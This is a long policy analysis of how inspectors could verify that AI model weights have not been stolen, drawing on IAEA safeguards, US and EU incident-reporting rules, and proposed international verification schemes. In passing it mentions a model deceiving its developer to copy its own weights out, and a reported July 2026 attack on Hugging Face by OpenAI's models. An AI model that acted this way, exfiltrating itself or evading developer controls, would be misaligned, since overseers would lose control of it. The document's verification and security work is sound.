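If one thief in five sells access to the model or publishes its answers, even a test that recognises 87.8% of copies would catch fewer than 18% of thieves. The one-in-five figure is hypothetical, and the thieves a government would fear most are probably the least likely to expose the model or its answers.

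Uranium is harder to hide than a stolen model, because it sheds particles that can last for years, as they did in Syria. Running a model leaves no comparable trace. The computers use electricity, but that doesn't reveal which model they are running, and the thief can delete the file in seconds.

But physical traces can also be unavailable or inconclusive. Inspectors could not take samples at the suspected waste stores in North Korea, and Iraq had stripped the buildings at Tuwaitha before they arrived in 1991. The particles from Iran do not show where the uranium went.

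The IAEA can demand a special inspection of a place it suspects, but a company that suspects a rival of running its stolen model has no comparable right to inspect the rival's computers.

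## What AI companies must report and what proposed agreements would check

The IAEA's checks start from what a state declares. AI companies also now have, or will soon have, a legal duty to report serious incidents. California, New York and the European Union all have rules covering the theft of model weights in some form, but the two American laws leave out most thefts.

### California and New York: only thefts that injure someone

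California's Senate Bill 53 became law in September 2025. It requires companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), unauthorised access to or removal of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

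Under this clause, a company that discovered a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt as a result. It would then have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Read literally, the 24-hour rule also does not cover a dangerous theft that has not yet injured anyone, because such a theft is not a critical safety incident.

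Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if no one is injured. If a model deceived the company to copy its own weights to an outside server, the company might have to report it, but it would not have to report a human spy who did the same thing.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version, which moved the law closer to California's, on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition, including the condition about death or injury.

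The version the legislature passed in 2025 was broader. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a company would have had to report the theft, accidental release or escape of a model's weights if the event provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A theft by a hostile state could well have met that test on the day the company discovered it.

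New York's deadline is stricter than California's. A company must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did, so it can't wait until its investigators are certain. A large developer that fails to report faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

### The European Union: theft without an injury

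The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and to protect the models against cyberattacks (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). The Act lets them rely on a code of practice to show that they comply.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is much more specific about weights. Companies that sign it must send a first report within five days of becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the "exfiltration" of weights. The definition covers any access to the weights, or transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or an unauthorised actor, and does not require an injury. Companies must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and keep their documentation for at least five years.

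| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which thefts of weights count | Those that result in death or bodily injury | Those that result in death or bodily injury | Any unauthorised access or transfer |
| Deadline for the first report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 5 days from becoming aware |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
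| What the public gets | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | An anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | The reporting rules don't provide for publication |

The European duty is weaker than the table suggests. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and under the code's glossary, the AI Act's definitions prevail over the code's own. The Act defines a serious incident as one that causes certain harms, including serious harm to property, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. A company could argue that a quiet theft has not harmed anything yet. A regulator could reply that losing exclusive control of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train is serious harm to property. The regulator seems to have the better argument, but the Commission's draft guidance doesn't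 settle the question because it doesn't address general-purpose models.

The wording on causes could also give a company an excuse not to report a theft. The code's deadlines apply when the involvement of a company's model led to the breach, and the European Commission's *Recital 115* refers to incidents caused by a model's "development or use". If a burglar copies the model file, the model did not cause the theft. But the code's definition of exfiltration clearly includes theft by outsiders, so its drafters must have meant to cover it.

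The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 was an early test of these rules. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack had to be reported under the Act but that future incidents may not have to be. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the attack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

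The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules a few weeks later, on 2 August, and can now demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines. It sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office could use such a request to ask a company whether anyone has stolen its weights, but the company can only answer from what it knows.

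### What the reports leave out

Both states exempt the American reports from their public-records laws, although officials may pass them to other parts of government. Under Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, the first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027. The summary will combine incidents and omit names, and officials must leave out anything that would compromise a company's cybersecurity, which would probably include a description of how somebody stole its weights.

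A company may be more willing to report a theft if the report is confidential, since its customers and competitors won't read about it. But outsiders can't use a confidential report to check whether the company's public assurances are true.

All three deadlines start only when the company knows of an incident, so none starts for a theft it never notices. Suppose a spy copies a model's weights on 1 January 2027 and the company notices on 3 May, after 122 days, the median for the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025. If every other condition is met, the New York report is due by 6 May, the European one by 8 May and the California one by 18 May. These dates differ by at most 12 days, far less than the four months the theft went unnoticed.

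A company that searches less carefully will have less to report. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring companies to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. California and New York let members of the public report incidents. These channels might reveal a stolen model that someone posts online, but are unlikely to reveal one that a government keeps on its own machines.

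The duties also differ in kind from a state's nuclear declaration. A state tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has, so inspectors can compare the list with what is in the store. AI companies must report events, but these duties do not require them to tell the regulator how many copies of their weights exist or where. The statement that a large developer must file with New York every two years lists its names, offices, main owners and contact people. In California, large developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights, and they may not make materially false statements about how they follow their own published rules. That ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a company that reasonably and honestly believed its weights were safe would not break the law by saying so, even if a thief already had them.

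### Baker and colleagues: declared and undeclared computing

Several researchers have proposed checks that go much further than incident reports. These checks are mostly meant for agreements between governments, such as a promise to test powerful models before releasing them widely.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, contains the closest counterpart to the IAEA's distinction between correctness and completeness. It covers only large-scale use of computing power, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months, and divides verification into two parts. Inspectors would first verify that the *declared* uses follow the rules, by checking that each model came from the training its developer described and has the required properties. They would then verify that there are no *undeclared*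 uses, by accounting for all the work done in known data centres and establishing that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

They propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Make chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
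| Devices that tap the links between chips | Compare the traffic with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Check that the declared work adds up to what the chips actually did | Needs trusted computers on which to repeat some of the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Give staff a safe way to report violations | Depends on how many people are in on the secret and how loyal they are |
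| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Look for violations from outside | Hard for other countries to check |

If each of the six layers independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it one time in 64. However, many of the technologies behind the first three are unbuilt or untested, and Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around those layers until much more research is done. On the same assumption, the last three alone would miss a violation one time in eight, and they are not fully independent. A small, loyal team could avoid producing a whistleblower, get through the interviews and leave little for spies to find.

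The sensors would let inspectors account for chip-hours much as a nuclear plant's material balance accounts for nuclear material. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can match 96% of them to declared work, 288,000 remain unexplained. A forbidden training run with 5,000 chips for three months would take about 10.8 million chip-hours. Three months of unexplained hours would cover only 8% of that, so the inspectors could rule out such a run at this site.

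They could not rule out that somebody was running a stolen model there. If one copy runs on 64 chips, it uses about 46,000 chip-hours a month, and the unexplained hours could run six copies. These figures are invented, but training a large model does take much more compute than running one copy of it.

If all six layers worked, they would certify that large-scale computing in the participating countries followed the agreed rules, but not that nobody had stolen a model, because a thief can copy the weights without significant computing power and run them below the threshold. The layers that rely on people are also meant to uncover secrets that several people know. A developer's own engineers know when it breaks an agreement, but perhaps nobody at the company knows when an outsider steals its weights. In that case, the useful whistleblower would be on the thief's staff.

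The checks could make theft easier, because a device that intercepts traffic between chips would be close to the weights, and a rival state would want to help design it. Baker and colleagues say any workable system must protect models, data and code from theft, and they propose that both sides vet the devices thoroughly.

### Scher and Thiergart: keeping the weights in a few places

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses how one government could confirm something about every use of another's model, for instance that the developer always runs a filter against weapons-related requests. The inspecting government would have to know of every running copy and confirm that each one has the filter.

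They suggest that the most promising way to account for every copy is to keep the weights in a small number of monitored data centres, under security strong enough that they can't leave. Ordinary security would not be enough, because the other government has to be able to verify it and it has to hold against insiders, including the developer and the country that hosts the site. Besides protecting its weights from outsiders, as it normally does, an AI company would have to prove that it could not take them out itself.

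Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that this would take one to five years to develop. They also describe other ways to know where a model is running, each with a serious drawback:

- The developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can read them, but those chips may not be secure enough.
- A central site could compute one small part of the model, such as a single layer, for everybody who uses it. The missing part would have to be very hard to reproduce. That is doubtful, since Zhu and colleagues removed a layer from a model and trained a replacement from scratch.
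- Controls on nearly all AI chips could prevent them from running unapproved models. Scher and Thiergart think this would be very difficult even if the model needed more than 64 leading chips, and probably infeasible if it ran on consumer hardware.

Limits on outgoing data would fit naturally into the first approach, because an inspector could test them without seeing the weights. But inspectors would also have to monitor people, drives and maintenance work for as long as the model mattered.

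If the arrangement worked, it would come closest to a certificate of no theft, but it would certify only that no copy had left the monitored sites since monitoring began. For an existing model, inspectors would have to reconstruct its past, as the IAEA's team did in South Africa, but without a material balance to help them. It would be better to start monitoring before the developer trains the model, so that no earlier copies exist. Governments would then have to agree to monitoring before they knew how capable the model would be.

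The plan also requires rivals to be quite open with each other. To judge whether a site is secure against insiders, the inspecting government has to learn how the site's defences work, which a thief would also want to know. Scher and Thiergart advise building AI data centres away from military sites so that inspectors do not see other secrets. They also mention that, in place of secure technical methods, a country could use cyber espionage to steal another's model and evaluate it. That might show one government what the other's model can do, but it could hardly be part of an agreement meant to prevent theft.

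### Why chips are easier to count than copies

For computing power itself, Scher and Thiergart prefer to track AI chips from the factory onwards, because they doubt that anyone can reliably find a secret data centre. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could establish how many exist and then do a balance:

chips missing = chips made − chips counted in data centres − chips confirmed destroyed

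If factories made 1,000,000 chips, inspectors counted 985,000 and records confirmed that 10,000 had been scrapped, 5,000 would be missing. That may be a concern, since Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips might be used together for a large training run. Inspectors can count chips, like fuel assemblies, without measurement error, so every missing one needs an explanation.

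Inspectors could begin this work almost immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. In a more advanced version, chips would prove their own location by replying to servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply also sets a limit on distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × response time / 2

A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. If somebody extracted the key, another device near the server could answer in the chip's place.

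Data centres are also physically conspicuous. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need up to 7 megawatts, excluding cooling. Anyone hiding that many chips has to hide a building's worth of equipment and its electricity supply. Completeness is still hard to establish, because developers can spread training across many small sites, smugglers move chips, and power use alone is a poor guide to what a chip is doing.

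The same balance does not work for copies of a model, because nobody knows how many exist, and a copy can be stored on a drive that uses no power. Even if inspectors knew where every AI chip was, they would not know how many drives held a particular file.

### Krawec: which of the IAEA's tools would work

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, rather than asking whether the agency as a whole is a good model. She judges each counterpart on its technical difficulty, the institutions it would need, who would support it and how soon it could start. She discusses three in detail and rates their overall feasibility as high, medium and low.

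She rates a public database of open sources as highly feasible. The IAEA's own system searches the web for terms connected with the nuclear fuel cycle, adds new items twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the entries for their countries. An AI version could collect model releases, research papers, patents, leaks and hardware shipping records. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any company or government.

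Such a database could provide evidence against a claim, but it would not certify anything. It would have picked up the public leaks of LLaMA and Miqu, but would probably miss a theft by an intelligence service. The IAEA's database is also more useful than an AI version would be at first, because IAEA analysts can compare news reports with what states have formally declared.

Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating because companies have to agree to it. Under the IAEA's scheme, states share trade data and other information beyond what their agreements require. AI companies already publish "system cards", which describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. Krawec suggests adding incident reports, known misuse and the results of attempts to break the model's safeguards. A company could also report that it knows of no theft, which would be useful if it had a record of admitting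 bad news, but the report would still only show what the company knew and chose to publish.

Krawec gives hardware inventories a low rating because they need a central body that can compel companies to report, and no such body exists. The inventories correspond to the itemised list of nuclear material that a facility must give the IAEA. Companies would report, in confidence, the chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment in a data centre. Inspectors could check these lists and certify that a site contains the hardware its operator declared. The lists would show how many storage units the site has, but not what is on them.

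The ratings measure how easily someone could introduce each tool, and the easiest of the three would provide the weakest evidence. Krawec proposes combining open sources, companies' disclosures and outside inspections, as the IAEA combines its three streams of information. That would catch more false statements, but at least one stream must be outside the company's control, and none of her three examples provides such a stream for copies of weights.

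### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

Politicians, researchers and company leaders have often suggested an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Krawec writes that others, including Michael Horowitz, have often dismissed the analogy as unworkable because the technologies differ, rules on AI would be hard to enforce, and states play a different role in AI.

The criticism that matters most for weight theft is that such an agency would copy the IAEA's institutions without the physical facts that make its inspections work. IAEA inspectors can weigh nuclear material and find traces of it, and a bomb programme needs large plants. If an agency had the same board, inspectors and yearly statement but examined something that anyone can copy without trace, its statement would sound like the broader conclusion but be worth much less. It might do harm if governments relied on it.

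Krawec replies that critics mostly compare the two fields at the level of whole organisations, and that several of the IAEA's tools do not depend on radioactivity. This is correct but incomplete. Published sources and photographs have given the agency some of its best leads, but those leads were to material that inspectors could look for, as they eventually did in Syria.

A stronger reply is that AI depends on computing power, which is physical. Chips can be counted, and training a leading model takes thousands of them for months, so an agency could learn a lot about who is training what. Baker and colleagues add that an inspected state's refusal to cooperate can itself count as a sign of a violation, as it does in nuclear safeguards. An agency could then raise the alarm without finding a hidden data centre.

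This reply seems convincing for an agreement that limits training. The main obstacle there is political, since no agency yet has the authority to count the chips. For weight theft, the critics are mostly right. An agency with every power the IAEA has still could not detect a copy on a drive in another country. The rule about refusals does not help much either, because the victim of a theft may cooperate fully and not know it happened. The exception is a model that has been monitored at a few sites for its entire existence, as Scher and Thiergart propose. Inspectors would then be watching the places a copy has to leave from and would not have to search everywhere it might have gone.

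## What a clean record would show about AI weight theft

If inspectors spend a year checking an AI company's data centres and find no sign that anyone has stolen a model's weights, that is some evidence that the weights are safe. But it is weaker evidence than the same result would be for a state under IAEA safeguards, because the company may not know what has happened to its weights and a theft can be over before anyone looks.

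### An honest declaration can be false

A government that hides a nuclear programme knows that it has one, and much of the IAEA's work relies on this. Inspectors can question officials and compare their answers. A president can confess, as South Africa's did, and a new government can open its predecessor's store, as Syria's did. The consequences of a false declaration also give a government a reason to tell the truth.

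None of this would detect a theft that the company hasn't noticed. Its staff would answer every question truthfully, and their accounts would agree. A fine for lying would make no difference, because nobody at the company is lying and the thief, who knows the truth, has not signed a declaration.

States don't always know about all of their own nuclear work either. South Korea's government said it learned only in 2004 that its own scientists had enriched uranium with lasers. But the government could ask the scientists involved, about 14 people at a national institute. If a foreign intelligence service copies a company's model weights, the company may have nobody to ask.

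Auditors deal with both situations. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, distinguishes fraudulent reporting from misappropriation of assets in its *Fraud Risk Resources*. When managers falsify the accounts, they know it, but when an employee steals from the company, the managers may not know. A hidden weapons programme resembles false accounts, and weight theft resembles stealing from the company. If an AI company discovers a theft and keeps quiet, its declaration becomes a lie, and interviews and whistleblowers become useful again.

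### A theft can be over in days

A weapons programme takes years, and inspectors who miss it one year may find it the next, because the buildings, staff and uranium are still there.

Nuclear material can also disappear quickly, which the IAEA calls abrupt diversion. Under the traditional criteria the IAEA described in 2014, inspections were frequent enough to detect such a loss within one month, three months or a year, depending on the material. Inspectors can detect the loss after the event because the material will still be missing.

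An intruder who copies a weights file in two days and leaves creates no such gap. The remaining evidence is the company's logs, which many companies delete after 90 days, and the copy itself, which is in a place the inspectors have no right to search.

Limits on outgoing data make a theft more like a weapons programme, because the thief has to keep an operation running inside the company for longer and inspectors get many more chances to notice it. If the thief hides the weights in outgoing answers, the check on those answers proposed by Rinberg and colleagues would lengthen a two-day theft to over a year.

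### What five clean years are worth

Bayes' rule, which earlier showed how much to read into a state's refusal of access, also gives the value of a clean record. Let *p* be the probability that a state had a hidden programme before the checks began, and *d* the probability that a year of checks would reveal it. If the programme continues throughout, then after *n* clean years

probability of a hidden programme = *p*(1 − *d*)^*n* / [*p*(1 − *d*)^*n* + (1 − *p*)]

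The numerator is the probability that a programme exists and inspectors missed it every year. The denominator is the numerator plus the probability that no programme exists. The formula assumes that inspectors clear up any false alarms and that their misses in different years are independent.

In this invented example, the initial probability of theft is 20%, and each year's checks have a 50% chance of detecting it. After one clean year, the probability of theft is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11%. After five clean years, it is 0.00625 / 0.80625, or about 0.8%.

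For theft, let the 20% be the chance that somebody steals the weights in any given year, and let inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing a theft in the year it happens and no chance later. One clean year again leaves about 11%. The second year brings a new 20% risk, though, and its checks reveal nothing about the first. The probability of at least one theft in five clean years is

1 − (1 − 0.111)^5 ≈ 44.5%

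| Clean years | Probability of a hidden programme | Probability of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 21% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 44.5% |

The checks are still worth having because without them the five-year figure would be 67%. A longer clean record makes a hidden nuclear programme less likely, but the chance that a model's weights have already been stolen rises over time even if the record stays clean.

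Better checks help a lot within a single year. If inspectors catch only 10% of thefts, one clean year leaves an 18% probability that they missed one. If they catch 90%, it leaves about 2%. But after five clean years, even a 90% detection rate leaves an almost 12% probability that they missed at least one theft. To bring that down to the state's 0.8%, inspectors would have to catch about 99.4% of thefts every year.

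The result also depends on the yearly chance of theft. If that chance is 2% instead of 20%, and inspectors catch half of all thefts, then after five clean years there is still about a 5% chance that a theft went undetected. Nobody knows the true yearly chance of theft for any AI company.

People who certify that a country is free of a disease use the same mathematics. A review of their methods, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, describes the task as "quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". The calculations often start from a neutral guess. *Combining information from surveys of several species*, a study of a tapeworm in Sweden, Finland and Norway, starts from a 50% chance that the parasite is present, although nobody had ever recorded it there. If an infection persists once established,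 the starting guess matters less with each clean year. With theft, however, an error in the estimated yearly chance affects every year's result.

Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009), in *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance for poliovirus*, gave less weight to Australia's past clean months because a traveller might bring the virus back. A state can similarly start a weapons programme after a clean year. If it has a 1% chance of doing so each year, the figure after five clean years is 1.7% instead of 0.8%, and it eventually settles at about 1%. It doesn't keep rising, because inspectors can still find a programme they missed at first.

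The discount can be severe if a disease often returns. *Chlamydia pecorum prevalence in South Australian koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) populations* estimates the confidence that an island's koalas are free of a bacterium after 22 years of surveillance. That confidence is 96.5% if the yearly chance of the bacterium arriving is 1%, but only 38.9% if the chance is 20%. These figures are for an infection affecting at least 1% of the animals. The same surveillance gave much higher confidence that more common infections were absent.

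Keeping old logs would help an AI company. If inspectors reread every past year's logs at each annual review, with an independent 50% chance of spotting an old theft each time, the five-year figure falls from 44.5% to about 21%. That is probably optimistic, since people who reread the same logs in the same way will mostly miss the same things. Rereading is more useful once investigators have learned something new. Google, for example, found Linwei Ding's earlier uploads only after hearing about his startup.

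### When every check misses the same place

From August 2014 to June 2016, Nigeria's health services found no wild poliovirus in children with sudden paralysis or in sewage. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these two checks together had a 5% to 9% chance of detecting the virus in any month if it was present. At 7%, the checks would miss the virus for 23 months in a row about 19% of the time (0.93^23). Starting from even odds that the virus was gone, 23 clean months raise the probability to 84% (1 / 1.19). The paper's full model gave 85%.

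In July 2016 the virus was found in Borno, a north-eastern state that conflict had made partly inaccessible. Genetic evidence suggested that it had circulated there undetected for a long time. An 85% estimate allows for that outcome, so the model was not exactly wrong. An earlier study had made a much stronger prediction, that if the virus survived, there was a more than 99% chance of detecting a case by the end of 2015.

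Nightingale and colleagues treated the paralysis reports and the sewage samples as independent, but they acknowledge that inaccessibility can weaken both. They found a mild correlation between the two but thought it too weak to change their conclusions. The standard measure of quality, the number of reported paralysis cases, was little help as a warning because it stayed above target in the vast majority of districts.

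If the inspectors' methods share a blind spot, there is a limit to how much extra clean years can lower the probability of a hidden weapons programme. Suppose one hidden programme in five is somewhere that none of the methods reach, and the inspectors have a 62.5% chance a year of finding the others. The overall chance of detection in the first year is still 50%, as before. But after five clean years the probability of a programme is 4.9%, compared with 0.8% without the blind spot, and no number of further clean years would bring it below 4.8%.

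When checks miss the same thefts, even a single clean year is weaker evidence that no theft occurred. Two independent checks that each catch half of all thefts would together catch 75%, leaving about a 6% probability of theft after one clean year. If both miss the same half, the second check adds nothing and the probability stays at 11%. This could easily happen at an AI company. Access logs and traffic monitors might both miss a copy that an engineer left on a contractor's server, and an intruder with an administrator's password might be able to tamper with both.

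Even a mathematical proof of security can miss a way for information to leak. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, describes a proof that information could pass through the storage of seL4, a small operating system, only where its security policy allowed. Five years later, the discovery of Spectre, a way of leaking data through the processor, broke that guarantee. A certificate that weights haven't been stolen therefore has to name the routes the inspectors checked, so that readers can see which ones were left out.

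### Testing the alarm

PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing a company's internal controls, requires auditors to test a control directly rather than infer that it works because they found no errors. By that rule, a record of no known thefts does not show that a company's monitoring would catch one.

Inspectors could test the monitoring by staging thefts. They would make a file of random numbers as large as the weights and, without warning the security team, try to get it out of the building over the network or on a drive. If the team caught 29 attempts in a row, the inspectors could be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of such attempts, because a team with a lower catch rate would catch 29 in a row less than 5% of the time. Showing a catch rate of at least 99.4% with the same confidence would take about 500 catches in a row. The tests would cover only the methods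 the inspectors had thought of.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that this limitation is inherent. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. Herley used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that record does not rule out someone guessing it later. An observer can still check whether a system meets a list of defined goals, such as a working limit on outgoing data. A successful attack could refute the separate claim that meeting those goals is enough to keep thieves out, but nothing could confirm it.

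Herley also points out that security requirements tend to accumulate, because a new attack is a reason to add one but no observation is a reason to remove one. The list of things inspectors must check would therefore tend to grow, and each certificate would tend to cost more.

### The strongest statement an inspector could defend

The statement should separate what the inspectors observed from what they infer, and it should be limited to particular models, sites, routes and dates. For a model with a small number of users, it could read:

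> We examined the security of the weights of model M (identified in Annex 1) at sites A and B from 1 January to 31 December 2027. The company listed every copy of the weights it knew of, and we searched both sites and found those copies and no others. We tested the limits on the outgoing connections in Annex 2, and they held all year. At most 55 gigabytes of data that we could not account for left through those connections, and we take the smallest usable copy of the weights to be 125 gigabytes. We found no sign that anyone carried the weights out on a drive or in a machine, and the company stopped 37 of our 40 trial removals. We settled every question we raised, using evidence that the people concerned could not have altered. We conclude that it is unlikely that anyone copied the weights out of these sites by these routes during the year. We draw no conclusion about other routes, other copies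 or other periods.

**Models.** Annex 1 would give each model's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if any number in the file changes. Without it, a company could let inspectors guard one file while it used another. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar problem with testing another country's model, since the testers have to know that it is the one in use. The annex should also list the unfinished versions that the company saved during training, because one of those might be nearly as useful to a thief.

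Line 2 is the strongest claim because it does not depend on anyone noticing a theft. If the service sends customers 30 gigabytes of answers a day and, as in Rinberg and colleagues' tests, at most 0.5% of that could be hidden data, no more than about 55 gigabytes could leak in a year. That is less than half the size of a 2-terabyte weight file after 16-fold compression. But the next year's inspectors would have to add the two years' totals, because a thief could collect part of the file in each year.

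Inspectors could write this line for few popular models. A service that sends out 1 terabyte a day could leak up to 1,825 gigabytes a year without the same check detecting it, so its inspectors could write only that they had found no sign of theft.

The 125-gigabyte size is an assumption. If a thief could compress the weights to 20 gigabytes, the same 55 gigabytes would be enough for two copies. Confidence in disease surveillance also depends on how rare an infection inspectors want to rule out. After five clean years, Watkins and colleagues were 96.9% sure that Australia had no polio infection affecting one person in 100,000, but only 56.5% sure that it had none affecting one in a million.

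The inspectors should control the test results and their own copy of the logs. Spies often stay hidden for months, so a statement signed on 1 January would leave almost no time to discover a December theft. Signing the following summer would be better. Better hardware could also strengthen the evidence. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that hardware-enforced custody of weights could give governments a basis for verifiable commitments. Inspectors could then concentrate on whether anyone had tampered with that hardware.

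Line 4, on open questions, would bar the inspectors from accepting a suspect's word, which Google at first did with Ding. If the inspectors can't settle a question, they should name it in the statement. If they can't tell whether it matters, they should decline to give an opinion, as the PCAOB tells auditors to do when they can't determine the effect of a later event.

The PCAOB's model audit report warns against projecting its findings into the future, because conditions can change and people may stop following procedures. The statement on weights would likewise cover only the year it names. The inspectors should not issue the next statement if the logs have a gap, if the company moves the weights to an unlisted site or if it refuses a test. They should also withdraw an old statement if new evidence undermines it, such as a compression method that makes a usable copy smaller.

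The IAEA's reports on Iran offer a model for announcing a lapse in assurance. In February 2013 the agency reported that it was still verifying Iran's declared material but, for lack of cooperation, could not vouch for the absence of undeclared material (quoted in Arms Control Law, *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran*, 2013). Readers could see which part of the assurance had lapsed and why. Inspectors of AI weights could similarly report that they were still testing the connections at site A but had not seen the logs at site B since May.

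The five lines could be public, but the annexes would have to stay confidential because a list of connections and failed tests would help a thief. The IAEA has the same problem with what it knows about nuclear plants, and it keeps safeguards data on a separate network open only to staff who need it.

### Line by line against the IAEA's formula

The table compares the statement with the conditions and conclusion that the IAEA publishes for the broader conclusion.

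| IAEA's broader conclusion | Statement on weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The agency has "completed all evaluations" | Line 4 | Similar, but the IAEA's staff have more freedom to decide when an answer is good enough |
| "no indication of the diversion of declared nuclear material" | Line 1 | Diverted uranium is missing from the store, but copied weights are still there, so line 1 is weak evidence |
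| "no indication of undeclared production or processing" at declared places | Lines 2 and 3 | The closest match; line 2 is stronger because it sets a maximum on what could have left |
| "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities" | None | Inspectors have no way to look for copies in the rest of the world |
| "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" | Line 5 | Covers only the named sites and routes, and is openly a judgement of probability |

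The fourth row is what makes the IAEA's conclusion "broader", and the statement on weights has no equivalent. That statement is closer to the agency's conclusion for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which covers only nuclear material in selected facilities.

Accountants also match their wording to how much they have checked. In a full audit they give "reasonable assurance", which the PCAOB describes as a high level of assurance. An older PCAOB standard, *AU 230.10*, called absolute assurance unattainable. In a review, which takes much less work, they say only that they are "not aware of any material modifications" that the accounts need, in the model wording from Caseware's *Review report required elements matrix*. Line 2 of the statement is closer to an audit and line 3 to a review.

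### Deterrence and awkward questions

Supporters of verification say it changes how governments behave. A Belfer Center paper (2024) argues that without effective checks, many states would have kept a nuclear weapons option open "just in case" their neighbours were doing the same. In a brochure foreword, the IAEA (2015) credits safeguards with helping to deter the spread of nuclear weapons, because early detection lets the agency alert the world.

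The record fits this view but doesn't prove it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counted at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest verification systems, and those systems detected all of them. The record would look the same whether the checks deterred everyone or had hardly ever been tested by someone trying to cheat.

Deterrence would also be weaker for weights. Under safeguards, inspectors check the state that might cheat, and that state faces the consequences if they catch it. Weights are usually stolen by someone other than the party being inspected. An intelligence service that gets caught loses its access and perhaps some diplomatic goodwill. An employee has more to lose, though Ding received a sentence of less than a year. Deterrence would work best under a treaty in which two governments promised not to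 steal each other's models, since a discovered theft could then end the treaty.

The better argument is that inspections reveal problems. To prepare for one, a company would have to list every copy of its weights and every outgoing connection, keep its logs for longer, and explain alerts that it might otherwise have ignored. It would probably find a forgotten copy or two, much as South Korea's government says it found the laser experiments. But a regulator could get this benefit by requiring the lists, the logs and the explanations, without having anyone sign line 5.

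### False comfort

Line 5 could also do harm, because readers will shorten it. "Unlikely, by these routes, in 2027" will become "the model has not been stolen" in a minister's speech or a company's advertising. The IAEA's narrower conclusion for Syria invited the same kind of misreading.

The harm would grow with repetition. Five clean statements in a row would look like a strong record, but with the invented figures used above, the probability that somebody had stolen the weights would have risen from 11% to 44.5%. A regulator who trusted the record might let the company train a stronger model on the same systems or relax its security rules. The IAEA takes a similar risk when it cuts routine inspections after the broader conclusion, but it can still find a programme it missed.

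Some critics think even the IAEA promises too much. A study by Patrick Roberts of Virginia Tech, summarised in NPEC's *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, concluded that safeguards may often be inadequate and called for clearer measures of performance. The trial removals in line 3 would be one such measure. Auditors acknowledge a similar weakness in their own work. PCAOB's *AU 230.12* warns that a properly performed audit may miss a fraud if people collude or falsify documents, and an insider who steals weights could do both.

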